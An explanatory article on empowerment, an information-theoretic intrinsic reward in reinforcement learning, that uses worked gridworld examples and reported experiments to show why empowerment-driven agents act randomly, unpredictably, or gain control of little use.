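# How empowerment-driven agents fail: random, unpredictable and wasteful behaviour, and weak links to external reward

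## Empowerment and the agent that maximises it

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its own future. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a simulated robot, a video game character or, in principle, an animal. Empowerment comes from information theory and is usually measured in bits. It is high when the agent's choice of action makes a large and reliable difference to what the agent will sense later, and zero when its actions make no difference. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, as a general measure of how good a situation is that would not need redesigning for each new task.

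Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, have since used empowerment as an internal reward. They build an agent that seeks situations where it has a lot of control, give it no task, and hope it will still behave usefully. It does in some simulated worlds, but in others it moves at random, behaves in ways its designers did not foresee, or gains control over something of no use to anyone.

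### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At every step the agent is in some *state*, such as the cell of a grid that it occupies. It takes an *action*, and the world passes to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. These probabilities are the world's *dynamics*. If every action has exactly one possible outcome in each state, the world is deterministic. Along with the new state the agent receives a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take (or the probability of taking each action), and learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected value of

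$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t .$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one when $\gamma = 0.9$, and about a thousandth as much when $\gamma = 0.5$.

Normally a designer sets an *external reward* for a task, such as points in a game or the distance left to a target. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes how this can fail. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent earns a reward only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room. An agent that explores by making occasional random moves almost never does either, so it has nothing to learn from. Designers can add smaller rewards along the way, but this takes expert knowledge and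 often goes wrong in ways they did not expect.

An *intrinsic reward* is one that the agent computes from its own experience, without reference to any task. Aubret and colleagues compare a student who does mathematics homework out of interest with a classmate who does it for the grade. Many intrinsic rewards are forms of curiosity, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states or learning to predict better. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that empowerment is meant to pick out preferred states once the agent knows how the world around it responds, not to drive exploration. A curious agent would leave a state of high empowerment to explore, but an empowerment-driven agent has no reason to, however little it knows about the rest of the world.

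### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, a roll of a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits, and a variable whose value is certain has 0 bits. Entropy is measured in nats if it is calculated with the natural logarithm instead of $\log_2$, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

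*Conditional entropy*, $H(Y \mid X)$, is the uncertainty that remains about $Y$, on average, for someone who knows $X$. The difference between the two is the *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Suppose someone sets a light switch by tossing a coin. If the switch works, its position determines whether the lamp is on, and the mutual information between the switch position and the lamp state is 1 bit. If the wire is broken, the mutual information is zero.

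Mutual information depends on how people use the switch as well as on the wiring. Someone who leaves a working switch on 99 times out of 100 sends very little information through it, though the switch is as good as before. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence by taking the best case over all ways of choosing the input:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, used "capacity" for the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably, a quantity that depends only on the channel.

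Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, show why this matters with the example of a state that has 100 available actions, 99 of which lead to the same outcome and one to a different outcome. If the agent picks uniformly among the actions, the mutual information between action and outcome is only about 0.05 nats, which suggests that the agent has almost no influence. The capacity is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which correctly reflects that the agent can reliably bring about either of two outcomes.

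### The definition of 2005

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv treated the world as a channel through which an agent sends messages to itself. The actions are the signal that goes in, and the reading of the agent's sensors some steps later is the signal that comes out. If the agent performs a sequence of $n$ actions, $A_t^n = (A_t, \dots, A_{t+n-1})$, and then reads its sensor, $S_{t+n}$, its *n-step empowerment* is the capacity of that channel. Written for an agent that starts in state $s$:

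$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(A_t^n ; S_{t+n} \mid s).$$

The expression equals $H(S_{t+n} \mid s) - H(S_{t+n} \mid A_t^n, s)$, so empowerment is high where the agent can bring about many different outcomes and each sequence of actions has a predictable outcome.

The number $n$ is the *horizon*, and nothing beyond the reach of $n$ actions affects the value. Empowerment also depends on the choice of sensor, because it covers only influence that the agent can perceive. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent on an endless grid looks five steps ahead and senses its own position and that of a box it can push. Its empowerment is 5.93 bits far from the box and up to 7.79 bits close to it, because pushing the box in different ways counts as reaching different outcomes. When they removed the box's position from the sensor, the value became 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the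 agent could still push the box. The designer chooses which parts of the future state to compute empowerment over, and these are called the *sensed variables*.

In this original form, the agent commits to the whole sequence of actions in advance, which is called *open-loop* control. In *closed-loop* control, it chooses each action after seeing what has happened so far. A closed-loop agent can do everything an open-loop one can, because it can ignore the feedback. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses this fact to show that the closed-loop value is never lower than the open-loop value. It can be higher in a noisy world. In a deterministic world, both kinds of agent can reach the same states, since an agent that knows its starting point and the dynamics can predict the feedback in advance.

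### Counting reachable states

Determinism simplifies the formula a great deal. If each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, then $H(S_{t+n} \mid A_t^n, s)$ is zero, and only the entropy of the outcome is left to maximise. Entropy is highest when all possible outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange this by spreading its probability evenly over outcomes and ignoring duplicate routes to the same place. The entropy of $N$ equally likely outcomes is $\log_2 N$. So in a deterministic world with discrete states

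$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log_2 (\text{number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in } n \text{ steps}).$$

For example, suppose an agent is in a 5 by 5 grid with walls around the outside. It senses its own position and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. If a wall blocks a move, the agent stays where it is. With a horizon of one step, we can compute its empowerment by counting neighbouring cells.

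| Kind of cell | How many on the grid | Cells within reach in one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 4 | 3 | $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits |
| Edge, not corner | 12 | 4 | $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits |
| Interior | 9 | 5 | $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits |

The top left corner shows the effect of the maximisation. There, "up", "left" and "stay" all leave the agent in place, so if it chose uniformly among its five actions, it would stay put three times in five and the mutual information would be 1.37 bits. Giving a probability of one third each to staying (by any mix of those three actions), "right" and "down" raises the mutual information to 1.58 bits, which is the capacity.

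These values agree with those of Klyubin and colleagues, who found $\log_2 5$ bits for a single step on an open grid and between 1 and 2.32 bits in a 10-by-10 walled maze. The value is lowest in dead ends, where the agent can only stay or go back.

### Seeking control and using it

Empowerment is a score for a state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, stresses that the score depends on the state, the dynamics and the available actions, not on the agent's policy. Strictly speaking, then, an agent cannot increase the empowerment of its current state. It can only move to a state with higher empowerment, or change the world so that its next state has higher empowerment.

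The simplest way to turn the score into behaviour is the greedy rule that Jung and colleagues used. At each step the agent predicts the state that each action would lead to, computes the empowerment of each of those states, and takes the action that leads to the highest. On the 5 by 5 grid an agent that starts in a corner compares 1.58 bits for staying with 2 bits for either neighbouring edge cell, and moves to the edge. There it compares again and steps into the interior. It has arrived after two moves. A more patient agent uses empowerment as its reward and learns a policy $\pi$ that maximises the discounted sum over everything that follows,

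$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}(s_t)\right],$$

so that it will cross a stretch of poor states to reach a rich one.

Neither agent acts according to the capacity-achieving action distribution in the definition. Salge and colleagues note that this distribution only serves to score the state, so the agent works out how it could affect the world without going on to do it. However, the 2005 paper remarks that the distribution can also be read as a guide to action for an agent meant to push as much information as possible into its sensors. An agent that followed this guide would behave quite differently from one that walks to the middle of the grid.

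Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) name the two ideas separately in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, building on a distinction that Philippe Capdepuy drew in 2011. *Potential empowerment* is the control an agent could exert from a state. This is the quantity defined above, and it is what this text means by the "empowerment" of a state. *Effective empowerment* is the control that a particular policy, or set of policies, actually exerts from that state. They illustrate the difference with a hiker on a mountain. One kind of competence is getting to the summit, from which many trails lead down, and staying there. Another is being able to walk down any of the trails on request.

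To put this formally they use *skills*. A skill is a policy that a label $z$ selects, so that the agent behaves in one way when the label is 1 and in another way when it is 2. If $Z$ is a randomly drawn label, $s$ the state in which the skill starts and $S_+$ a state that the agent visits later, then

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(s; \pi) = I_{\pi}(S_+ ; Z \mid s), \qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s) = \max_{\pi} \mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(s; \pi).$$

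Effective empowerment is high when an observer who sees where the agent ends up can tell which label it was following. It differs from the 2005 definition in two ways. Skills are closed-loop, and Ji and colleagues draw the time of $S_+$ at random, with later times less likely, instead of looking exactly $n$ steps ahead, so the discount factor replaces the horizon.

The 5 by 5 grid illustrates the difference, again with one step of lookahead. In an interior cell the potential empowerment is 2.32 bits, the highest value on the grid. An agent there with two skills, "go left" and "go right", that follows each half of the time exerts 1 bit of control. An agent that does the same thing whatever the skill label exerts none. An agent that has one skill for each of the five actions, and chooses among them uniformly at random, achieves the full 2.32 bits.

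*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to seek empowered states and a set of skills that start from wherever this policy arrives. The skills provide an estimate of how much control a state offers, which is the first policy's reward. The paper describes the first policy as gathering empowerment and the skills as spending it. In one simulation, a walking robot shares an arena with a ball, and the ball's position is the only sensed variable. Under the first policy, the robot walks up to the ball and stays near it. The skills then make it kick the ball in different directions.

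Much of the work on empowerment concerns only the second half of this arrangement. Skill-learning methods usually start from a fixed or nearly fixed state and maximise effective empowerment from there. They have no policy for seeking a better starting state. The success or failure of skill learning is therefore only indirect evidence about agents that seek empowered states, and vice versa.

### Keeping one's options open

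In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues gave a reason to expect useful behaviour from an agent without a task. They started from examples in which having options is an advantage. Status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money gives a person more things to do with the day, and good players of the board game Othello value mobility, the number of moves open to them. Acquiring options is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who does not yet know what to do. They condensed this into a rule of thumb, "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

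Salge and colleagues give the everyday example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without it. Jung and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper who doesn't know the kicker's habits and stands in the middle of the goal for a penalty kick.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, add a biological reason. Evolution gives sparse feedback, and an animal can try only a tiny part of all possible behaviours in its lifetime. It would benefit from a guide that is *local*, meaning that it evaluates the present state without information about the distant future, and *universal*, meaning that it works the same way for any body and surroundings. Empowerment meets both conditions. A dead agent has zero empowerment because all its actions have the same result,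 so an agent that maximises empowerment is averse to death without anyone having to specify this.

Early experiments supported the idea. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a standard test problem in which a taxi on a 5 by 5 grid has to fetch a passenger and deliver them. The values ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to roughly 5 and 16 distinct outcomes. The corners scored low and the middle high, as on the plain grid. But picking up and dropping off a passenger are extra ways to change the world, so they raised the scores of the cell where a passenger was waiting and of the destination once the passenger was aboard. Those cells are the subgoals of the taxi's task, even though the computation did not use the task.

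The same researchers then used the greedy rule to control three simulated machines. One was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it in a single swing. Empowerment over 125 possible action sequences was enough for the agent to swing the pendulum back and forth, raise it and keep it balanced upright, almost exactly as a controller with this goal written into its cost function did. The rule also kept a bicycle upright from a wide range of starting positions, and it brought an acrobot, a two-link robot that resembles a gymnast on a high bar, into a handstand.

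These results are impressive, but in all three tasks the machine has to stay in a small region where it remains controllable, and it loses its options if it leaves. Jung and colleagues think empowerment is particularly well suited to problems of this class. Although the machines had no goal, the designers set the horizon and the amount of artificial noise for each one by trial and error, and they gave the acrobot a ready-made balancing action that they had derived for the handstand position.

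Salge and colleagues stated the general expectation explicitly as the *AI Empowerment Hypothesis*, which is that empowerment provides a task-independent motivation and that the resulting behaviour is "beneficial for a range of goal-oriented behaviour". They presented it alongside two hypotheses about biology, one that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and the other that evolution tends to increase it. They did not regard any of the three as established. They noted that the AI hypothesis has an exception, because an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state its designer wants if that state is not highly empowered. Ji and colleagues have since proved a version of the AI hypothesis for small discrete worlds, along with results that limit it elsewhere.

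The hypothesis raises four questions. The first is whether the agent acts purposefully, since the nine interior cells of the 5 by 5 grid share the top score, and a reward that is the same everywhere gives no direction. The second is whether its designers can predict its behaviour, since the scores depend on the dynamics, the horizon and the sensed variables, and there is no stated goal to predict it from. The third is how much computation and exploration it needs, since five actions give 3,125 five-step sequences to consider, and an agent in an unfamiliar world must first find out what its actions do. The fourth is whether the control it gains helps with a task that somebody wants done.

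## Random behaviour in very simple environments

In a very simple world, an empowerment-driven agent can act at random for two reasons. One is *indifference*, where all the states within reach are equally empowered, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. The other is *rewarded randomness*, where the agent earns its highest reward by choosing its actions at random. Indifference mainly affects agents that seek potential empowerment, while rewarded randomness affects agents that maximise effective empowerment. The resulting behaviour may look the same, but the two causes need different remedies.

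### Worlds where every state scores the same

Take the 5 by 5 grid from the previous section and replace its outer walls with edges that wrap around, so that an agent that leaves on the right comes back in on the left. Its actions and its sensor stay the same. In one step it can reach 5 cells: its own and the four next to it. In two steps it can reach 13, because eight more cells are two moves away. There are no walls to get in the way, so these counts are the same wherever the agent starts, and in all 25 cells

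$$\mathcal{E}_1(s) = \log_2 5 \approx 2.32 \text{ bits}, \qquad \mathcal{E}_2(s) = \log_2 13 \approx 3.70 \text{ bits}.$$

Looking further ahead doesn't help, because the agent can reach 21 cells in three steps and all 25 in four from any starting cell. Shifting the whole grid by one cell in any direction leaves its dynamics unchanged, so all cells have the same score at every horizon.

An agent that follows the greedy rule therefore compares five equal numbers at every step, so its behaviour depends on how its programmer chose to break ties. If it picks at random among the best actions, it wanders aimlessly. If it takes the first action on its list, it travels up the same column forever when that action is "up" and never moves when it is "stay". An agent that maximises the discounted sum of future empowerment has the same problem. With a discount factor of 0.9, every policy yields 2.32 /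 (1 − 0.9) = 23.2 bits, so every policy is optimal.

Exact ties may disappear if the agent only estimates empowerment from a random sample of action sequences, but then its sampling errors determine what it does. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) shows that sampling can matter a lot even in a highly structured world. In a simulated world of blocks with spreading lava, the agent built a small island in some runs, moved underground in others, and sometimes held the lava back with a dam and a trench. All of these were reasonable ways to keep its options open. On the wraparound grid, any differences in estimated empowerment would come only from sampling error.

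The wraparound grid is artificial, but empowerment was also the same everywhere when Klyubin and colleagues hid the pushable box from their agent. Salge and colleagues say uniform empowerment is typically the least interesting case for applications, since it provides "no gradient for action selection".

### Ties that depend on the horizon

Empowerment can become just as flat in a world with walls if the agent looks too far ahead. The table shows how empowerment changes on the original walled grid as the horizon grows.

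| Horizon | Empowerment at the centre | Empowerment in a corner | Cells that share the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits | $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits | 9 |
| 2 | $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits | $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits | 1 |
| 4 | $\log_2 25 \approx 4.64$ bits | $\log_2 15 \approx 3.91$ bits | 1 |
| 6 | $\log_2 25 \approx 4.64$ bits | $\log_2 22 \approx 4.46$ bits | 13 |
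| 8 | $\log_2 25 \approx 4.64$ bits | $\log_2 25 \approx 4.64$ bits | 25 |

At horizon 1 the greedy agent leaves the edge and then has no preference among the nine interior cells. With random tie-breaking, it wanders around them indefinitely. At horizon 4 its behaviour is not random, because the centre is the only cell from which it can reach the whole grid within four moves. An agent that starts in a corner passes through cells from which it can reach 18, 22 and 23 cells, including the one it is in, then arrives at the centre on its fourth move and stays there. As the horizon grows further, the agent can reach the whole grid from more cells around the centre, and at horizon 8 it can do so even from the corners. It then has no preference among any of the cells, as on the wraparound grid.

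Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, measured both kinds of flatness in empowerment scores in larger worlds. In a world with a pushable box, empowerment was constant wherever the box lay beyond the horizon. Scores were also flat, for the opposite reason, in a network of 400,000 nodes where a few nodes had very many links. As the horizon grew to seven steps, the agent became able to reach almost any node from almost any other, and nearly all nodes scored the same. Anthony calls such a world "boring", because the agent can do anything it wants from any position. In both worlds Anthony measured only the scores, and no agent acted on them.

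Better sensors can have the same effect as a longer horizon. Salge and colleagues imagine an agent that senses every action it has taken as well as its position. Each sequence of actions then leads to a different sensed state, even if the agent spends the whole time pushing against a wall. On the 5 by 5 grid, four-step empowerment would be $\log_2 5^4 \approx 9.29$ bits in every cell, including the corners. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that knows everything and can do everything finds no structure in its world to guide it.

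Anthony also points out that two states can lead to the same number of other states within three steps, even if those other states are dead ends in one case and full of options in the other. Three-step empowerment gives both the same score, but an agent that maximises the discounted sum can distinguish them because it also counts the empowerment of later states. States on the wraparound grid do not differ in this way.

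### When random action earns the most

Now suppose that the agent's reward is effective empowerment, the control that its policy actually exerts. Looking one step ahead, this is the mutual information between the agent's action $A$ and the next state $S'$ under its current policy $\pi$. Anatoly Belikov, in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls it *on-policy empowerment* and writes it, among other ways, as

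$$I_\pi(A;S' \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid S', s).$$

The term $H(A \mid s)$ is the entropy of the policy, which is high if the agent's next action is hard to predict. The term $H(A \mid S', s)$ is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the result is known.

On the wraparound grid each action leads to a different cell, so the next cell always reveals the action and $H(A \mid S', s) = 0$. The reward then equals the entropy of the policy, so the agent gets the most reward, 2.32 bits per step, by choosing each of the five actions with equal probability. An agent that always goes up gets no reward, because its policy makes only one outcome possible.

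A learning algorithm can arrive at uniformly random behaviour by rewarding individual actions. When the result reveals which action was taken, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $\log_2 (1/\pi(a \mid s))$, which is larger for rarer actions. Suppose the agent goes up 90% of the time and takes each of the other four actions 2.5% of the time. It receives 0.15 bits for going up and 5.32 bits for any other action, an average of 0.67 bits. Learning therefore makes the rare actions more common until all five bring the same reward.

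Planning ahead doesn't change the answer on this grid. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, study agents that maximise the entropy of their own future actions. Where results reveal actions, this is the same objective as the discounted sum of on-policy empowerment. If $s'_a$ is the cell that action $a$ leads to, their equations for the optimal value and policy reduce to

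$$V(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{\gamma V(s'_a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\gamma V(s'_a)}.$$

Every cell of the wraparound grid has the same value, so every action gets the same probability.

The uniform policy is only optimal if each action has a distinct result. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives a more general rule for deterministic worlds. The agent should weight each sequence of actions by one over the number of sequences that end in the same place, so that it reaches every end state equally often. Over two steps on the wraparound grid, 25 sequences lead to 13 cells, and five of them return the agent to its starting cell. An agent that chooses uniformly among its actions therefore returns to the start 20% of the time and achieves 3.54 bits. The best policy returns one time in 13 and achieves the full 3.70 bits. An agent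 following it strays a little further than an ordinary random walk, but its behaviour is still random.

Duplicate actions can make the best policy much less uniform. When all actions but one lead to the same outcome, as in the example from Jung and colleagues, the best policy takes the remaining action with probability one half, so the agent picks between the two outcomes at random with equal probability.

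With continuous actions, such as the force of a motor, the agent also has a reason to make its random movements large. Belikov considers an agent whose next state equals its action plus a small amount of noise. When the agent draws its actions from a wider range, the noise obscures them less, so the next state carries more information about the action. Unless the designer caps the range, the agent can raise its reward without limit by widening it.

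### The notebook and the canvas

Belikov uses a robot and a card dealer to show what this could mean outside a grid. The dealer lays a random card on the table at each step, and the robot waves left if the card is red and right if it is black. Anyone who later looked through the stack could work out every wave, so under one form of the multi-step reward the robot earns up to one bit per card just for copying. A stricter form gives no reward for copying, because it counts only the uncertainty in each action that remains once the robot has seen the card.

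But if the robot has a notebook, everything it writes stays on the page, so all its actions can be read from the notebook. The strict reward over $k$ steps with $K$ available symbols is then at most $k \log K$, which the robot reaches by writing uniformly random symbols. Ten random letters from a 26-letter alphabet would give a reward of 47 bits, while ten letters of English would give less because each letter is partly predictable from the ones before it. Belikov concludes that the policy "might learn" to fill the notebook with random symbols.

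An agent that can change the pixels of an image has a similar incentive. Empowerment does not favour regular or meaningful pictures, so the agent may produce something that looks like noise. Belikov suggests an extra reward for mutual information between different parts of the image. A blank image would earn nothing because its parts do not vary, and random noise would earn nothing because its parts are independent. But Belikov warns that the agent could score well with barcodes or repeated textures.

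### What agents have done in experiments

Belikov's paper is a perspective article and tutorial with no experiments on the notebook or the canvas. The case for random behaviour is based on derivation, and no published experiment appears to report an empowerment-driven agent that acted at random for either of the reasons above.

In the closest experiments, agents behave quite differently. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote put several agents on a walled 5 by 5 grid with an uncertain food supply in two opposite corners. Each step used energy, and an agent that ran out could no longer move. The empowerment agent mostly stayed around one of the food sources. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) criticises empowerment for the opposite fault: agents settle into deterministic behaviour in environments they know. This fits the analysis of the walled grid at horizon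 4, where one state is clearly best and the agent goes there and stays. These findings are limited evidence about worlds with flat scores or agents that maximise effective empowerment.

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, came closer to testing rewarded randomness. They trained two neural networks to predict what the agent would sense next, only one of which received the agent's action as input. The intrinsic reward was how much knowing the action improved the prediction, which is related to on-policy empowerment under assumptions they list. They added it to an external reward for completing a task in small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys. In two of three tasks the agent learned faster than one without the intrinsic reward, and in the third there was no significant difference. They report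 no aimless behaviour, but they measured how fast the agents learned, not how random their actions were. Random actions may even have helped, since an agent has to find a sparse reward by chance before it can learn from it.

### Possible remedies

The obvious remedy for rewarded randomness is to reward potential empowerment instead. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) notes that the capacity-achieving distribution may include many action sequences that lead to bad outcomes, but that an agent using the distribution only to score states never has to carry them out. This removes rewarded randomness completely but does not address indifference. On the wraparound grid, a potential-seeking agent with random tie-breaking moves exactly like one that maximises one-step effective empowerment. A designer could tell them apart by forcing both to go up at every step. The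 potential-seeking agent's reward would stay the same, while the other's would fall from 2.32 bits to zero.

Skills offer another remedy for random behaviour in agents that maximise effective empowerment. An agent with one skill per action can carry out each skill deterministically. The only randomness comes from drawing the skill's label, and a user with a goal can choose the label instead. The agent still moves at random during training, but it learns to do different things on request.

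Changing the horizon only helps with indifference, and only if the world has some structure to find. On the walled grid, any horizon from 2 to 4 picks out the centre. On the wraparound grid no horizon works. Anthony suggests starting with the lowest possible horizon and raising it until differences appear, or else exploring at random, which rather concedes the point for worlds where none ever do. (In larger worlds the choice of horizon can also move the preferred state.)

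For an agent that maximises effective empowerment, a longer horizon may simply replace indifference with a reward for random behaviour. In another of Belikov's examples, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice and then sees whether its two choices differed. If it chooses at random and forgets its first choice, neither choice has a visible effect on its own, so the one-step reward is zero. The two choices together determine the result, so the two-step reward can reach 1 bit. To earn the full bit, the agent has to make both results equally likely.

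Adding a cost for movement breaks the ties on the wraparound grid but doesn't produce useful behaviour. If moving costs anything and staying is free, a potential-seeking agent stays put forever. An agent rewarded for one-step effective empowerment becomes less random but keeps moving. The policy that maximises entropy minus cost gives each action a probability proportional to $2^{-c(a)}$, where $c(a)$ is its cost in bits. At a cost of 1 bit per move, the agent stays put one third of the time and moves in each direction one sixth of the time.

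A limited energy supply is more promising, because it makes some places matter more than others. Belikov proposes a world where every action uses energy and the agent's movements become unreliable when it runs low, so it loses empowerment unless it recharges. This would give a potential-seeking agent a reason to stay within reach of a charger and make it much less indifferent to where it is. There is some evidence that scarcity also limits random behaviour when randomness itself is rewarded. In the food experiment, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote included an agent whose only reward was the entropy of its actions. It headed for food when it needed to and otherwise roamed between the two sources, depending on its energy and on what it believed about the food.

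Adding a task reward removes the agent's indifference wherever the task favours some actions over others. But on the wraparound grid, empowerment adds the same amount to every policy's total reward, so a potential-seeking agent behaves as it would with the task reward alone. With effective empowerment, the intrinsic reward acts like the entropy bonus that designers often add in ordinary reinforcement learning to keep an agent exploring. The agent favours actions that help with the task and chooses at random among equally good ones. If one action earns a task reward worth 5 bits and the other four earn nothing, the best one-step policy takes that action 89% of the time. A larger task reward brings this closer to 100%, but the agent has no reason to stop acting at random until it has found that reward.

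## Why behaviour is hard to predict in complex environments

An agent is highly empowered only where it can reach many different outcomes and predict which one its chosen actions will produce. An observer who doesn't know which actions the agent will choose faces the whole range of outcomes. At the centre of the walled 5 by 5 grid, for example, an agent with four moves ahead of it could end up in any of the 25 cells, which can leave an observer with up to 4.64 bits of uncertainty. A dead agent is perfectly predictable and has no empowerment. Randomness that the agent doesn't control adds no empowerment either. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent in front of a screen of white noise, which gains no empowerment from the noise unless it can control the pixels.

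If the agent follows the greedy rule, anyone with the same model of the world can compute the same scores and work out each move in advance. On the 5 by 5 grid, this takes a few minutes with pencil and paper. In a large world, there is often no quicker way to get the scores than to run or train the agent, so its designers find out what it does by watching it. They can still predict roughly what kind of behaviour to expect.

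### General tendencies and particular means

Some predictions follow almost directly from the definition of empowerment. The agent should stay alive, collect resources that make new outcomes possible, and keep its access to the rest of the world open. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues tested a small example on a grid where a key at one end of a hallway lets the agent enter cells it otherwise could not. The agent started at the other end, fetched the key, then went to the centre of the grid and stayed there, and the grid is small enough that a reader can predict this whole route.

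*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* describes agents in larger worlds made of blocks, loosely modelled on Minecraft. The agent can walk, pick up or put down a block on any of its six sides, destroy the block it is carrying, or do nothing. Before each move, it simulates each of its 12 possible actions, tries 1,000 random sequences of 15 further actions after each one, and counts the different positions it reaches. It then takes the action with the highest count.

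In one world, a stream of lava cut the agent off from the larger part of the land. Nearly every agent immediately built a bridge by taking an earth block from one step back from the lava, placing it on the stream and walking across. The agents had no goal of crossing and never planned the whole bridge, but each step increased the number of positions they could reach. Someone who understood the rule could have guessed that they would try to cross. Afterwards the agents did many different things, such as digging holes or building staircases, probably because no further change to the world brought such a large gain.

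The experiment with spreading lava shows even more clearly that it can be easier to predict whether an agent will survive than how. All the runs began from an identical world, and in about 50 of them no agent died. Agents ended up on islands, in tunnels or behind dams. A prediction that an agent would survive would have been very accurate, but a prediction that it would dig a cave and seal the entrance would have been wrong most of the time, because the island was the most common solution.

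### One rule in three bodies

The same researchers also varied the agent's body while keeping the rule the same. They put three kinds of agent in a world 3 by 3 blocks wide and 8 high, with earth filling the lowest five levels, and let each take 1,000 actions. One kind could climb up a single block, one couldn't climb, and one could fly.

The climbing agent usually dug down and used the earth to build something like a staircase, which gave it quick access to the whole height of the world. Its behaviour also varied the most of the three. The flying agent treated earth as an obstacle. It dug out the middle of the world, destroyed the blocks it removed, and often left the corners standing because clearing them was not worth leaving its central position. The non-climbing agent mostly stayed where it was. If it dug itself into a hole, it could never get out, so digging would lose it more positions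 than it gained. Its score still included all the positions it could have reached by digging, even though it never used that option.

Each behaviour makes sense afterwards, and the researchers note that one could tell from the blocks left behind how the agent was able to move. Predicting the behaviour is harder, because the rule had no term for stairs or earth, and the designer would have had to work out how useful stairs are to an agent that climbs one block at a time. The climbing and flying agents each made a world that suited their own body better than the other's, although the climber sometimes accidentally produced a layout that was also good for flying.

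### What the agent senses

A designer can change an agent's behaviour by changing which variables it senses, even when its body and world stay the same. The clearest evidence comes from *Scaling Empowered Agents*, where one policy increases empowerment and a set of skills uses it. The results depend on how the policy and skills are trained.

In each training episode, Ji and colleagues run the first policy for 100 steps, which brings the agent to some state $s_0$. The program then draws a random skill label $z$, and the agent follows that skill for the rest of the episode, which is 300 steps in the robot simulations. Meanwhile a classifier learns to guess the label from $s_0$ and a state $s_+$ that the agent reached later. The skill policy earns more reward the easier its label is to guess, so the skills come to lead to different places. If $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing a label and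 $q$ the probability that the classifier gives to the right one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(z \mid s_0, s_+)}{p(z)}\right] \le I(Z; S_+ \mid s_0) \le \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0).$$

The program can estimate the quantity on the left, which can't exceed the true empowerment of $s_0$. It is lower than the true empowerment if the classifier is inaccurate or the skills are not the best possible. The first policy's reward is this estimate, averaged over eight random labels.

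This arrangement makes behaviour harder to predict for a reason that doesn't apply to the small grids. A state scores well only if the agent has already learned skills that work there, and the agent learns skills only in the places where the first policy takes it, so the scores keep shifting during training. The two policies also depend on each other. When the researchers trained them separately from the same starting state, the skills were still meaningful, but the first policy did not reliably find its way to good states.

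Two of their experiments used the same arena, with a four-legged walking robot and a ball. In Ant, the classifier received all 42 numbers that describe the robot and the ball, including joint angles and positions. The first policy walked to the central region of the arena and stayed there, and the skills then spread out in different directions. In AntSoccer, the ball-kicking experiment described earlier, the classifier received only the ball's two coordinates. The policies received all the variables in both versions, and the only difference was which variables counted towards empowerment.

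The comparison is slightly confounded because in AntSoccer the ball starts at the centre of the arena and the robot starts much closer to it, so at first going to the ball is nearly the same as going to the centre. The skills are better evidence, because a robot that senses its whole body can show which skill it is following by where it walks, while one that senses only the ball has to move the ball.

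A third simulation, BuilderBench, has a robot gripper and three cubes in a walled play area, and the sensed variables are the cubes' nine position coordinates. The first policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, and the skills knocked the cubes in different directions. A designer who chose these variables would surely have expected the gripper to approach the cubes. It is harder to predict whether the gripper would stack, line up or scatter them, because all three would make the outcomes of different skills distinguishable.

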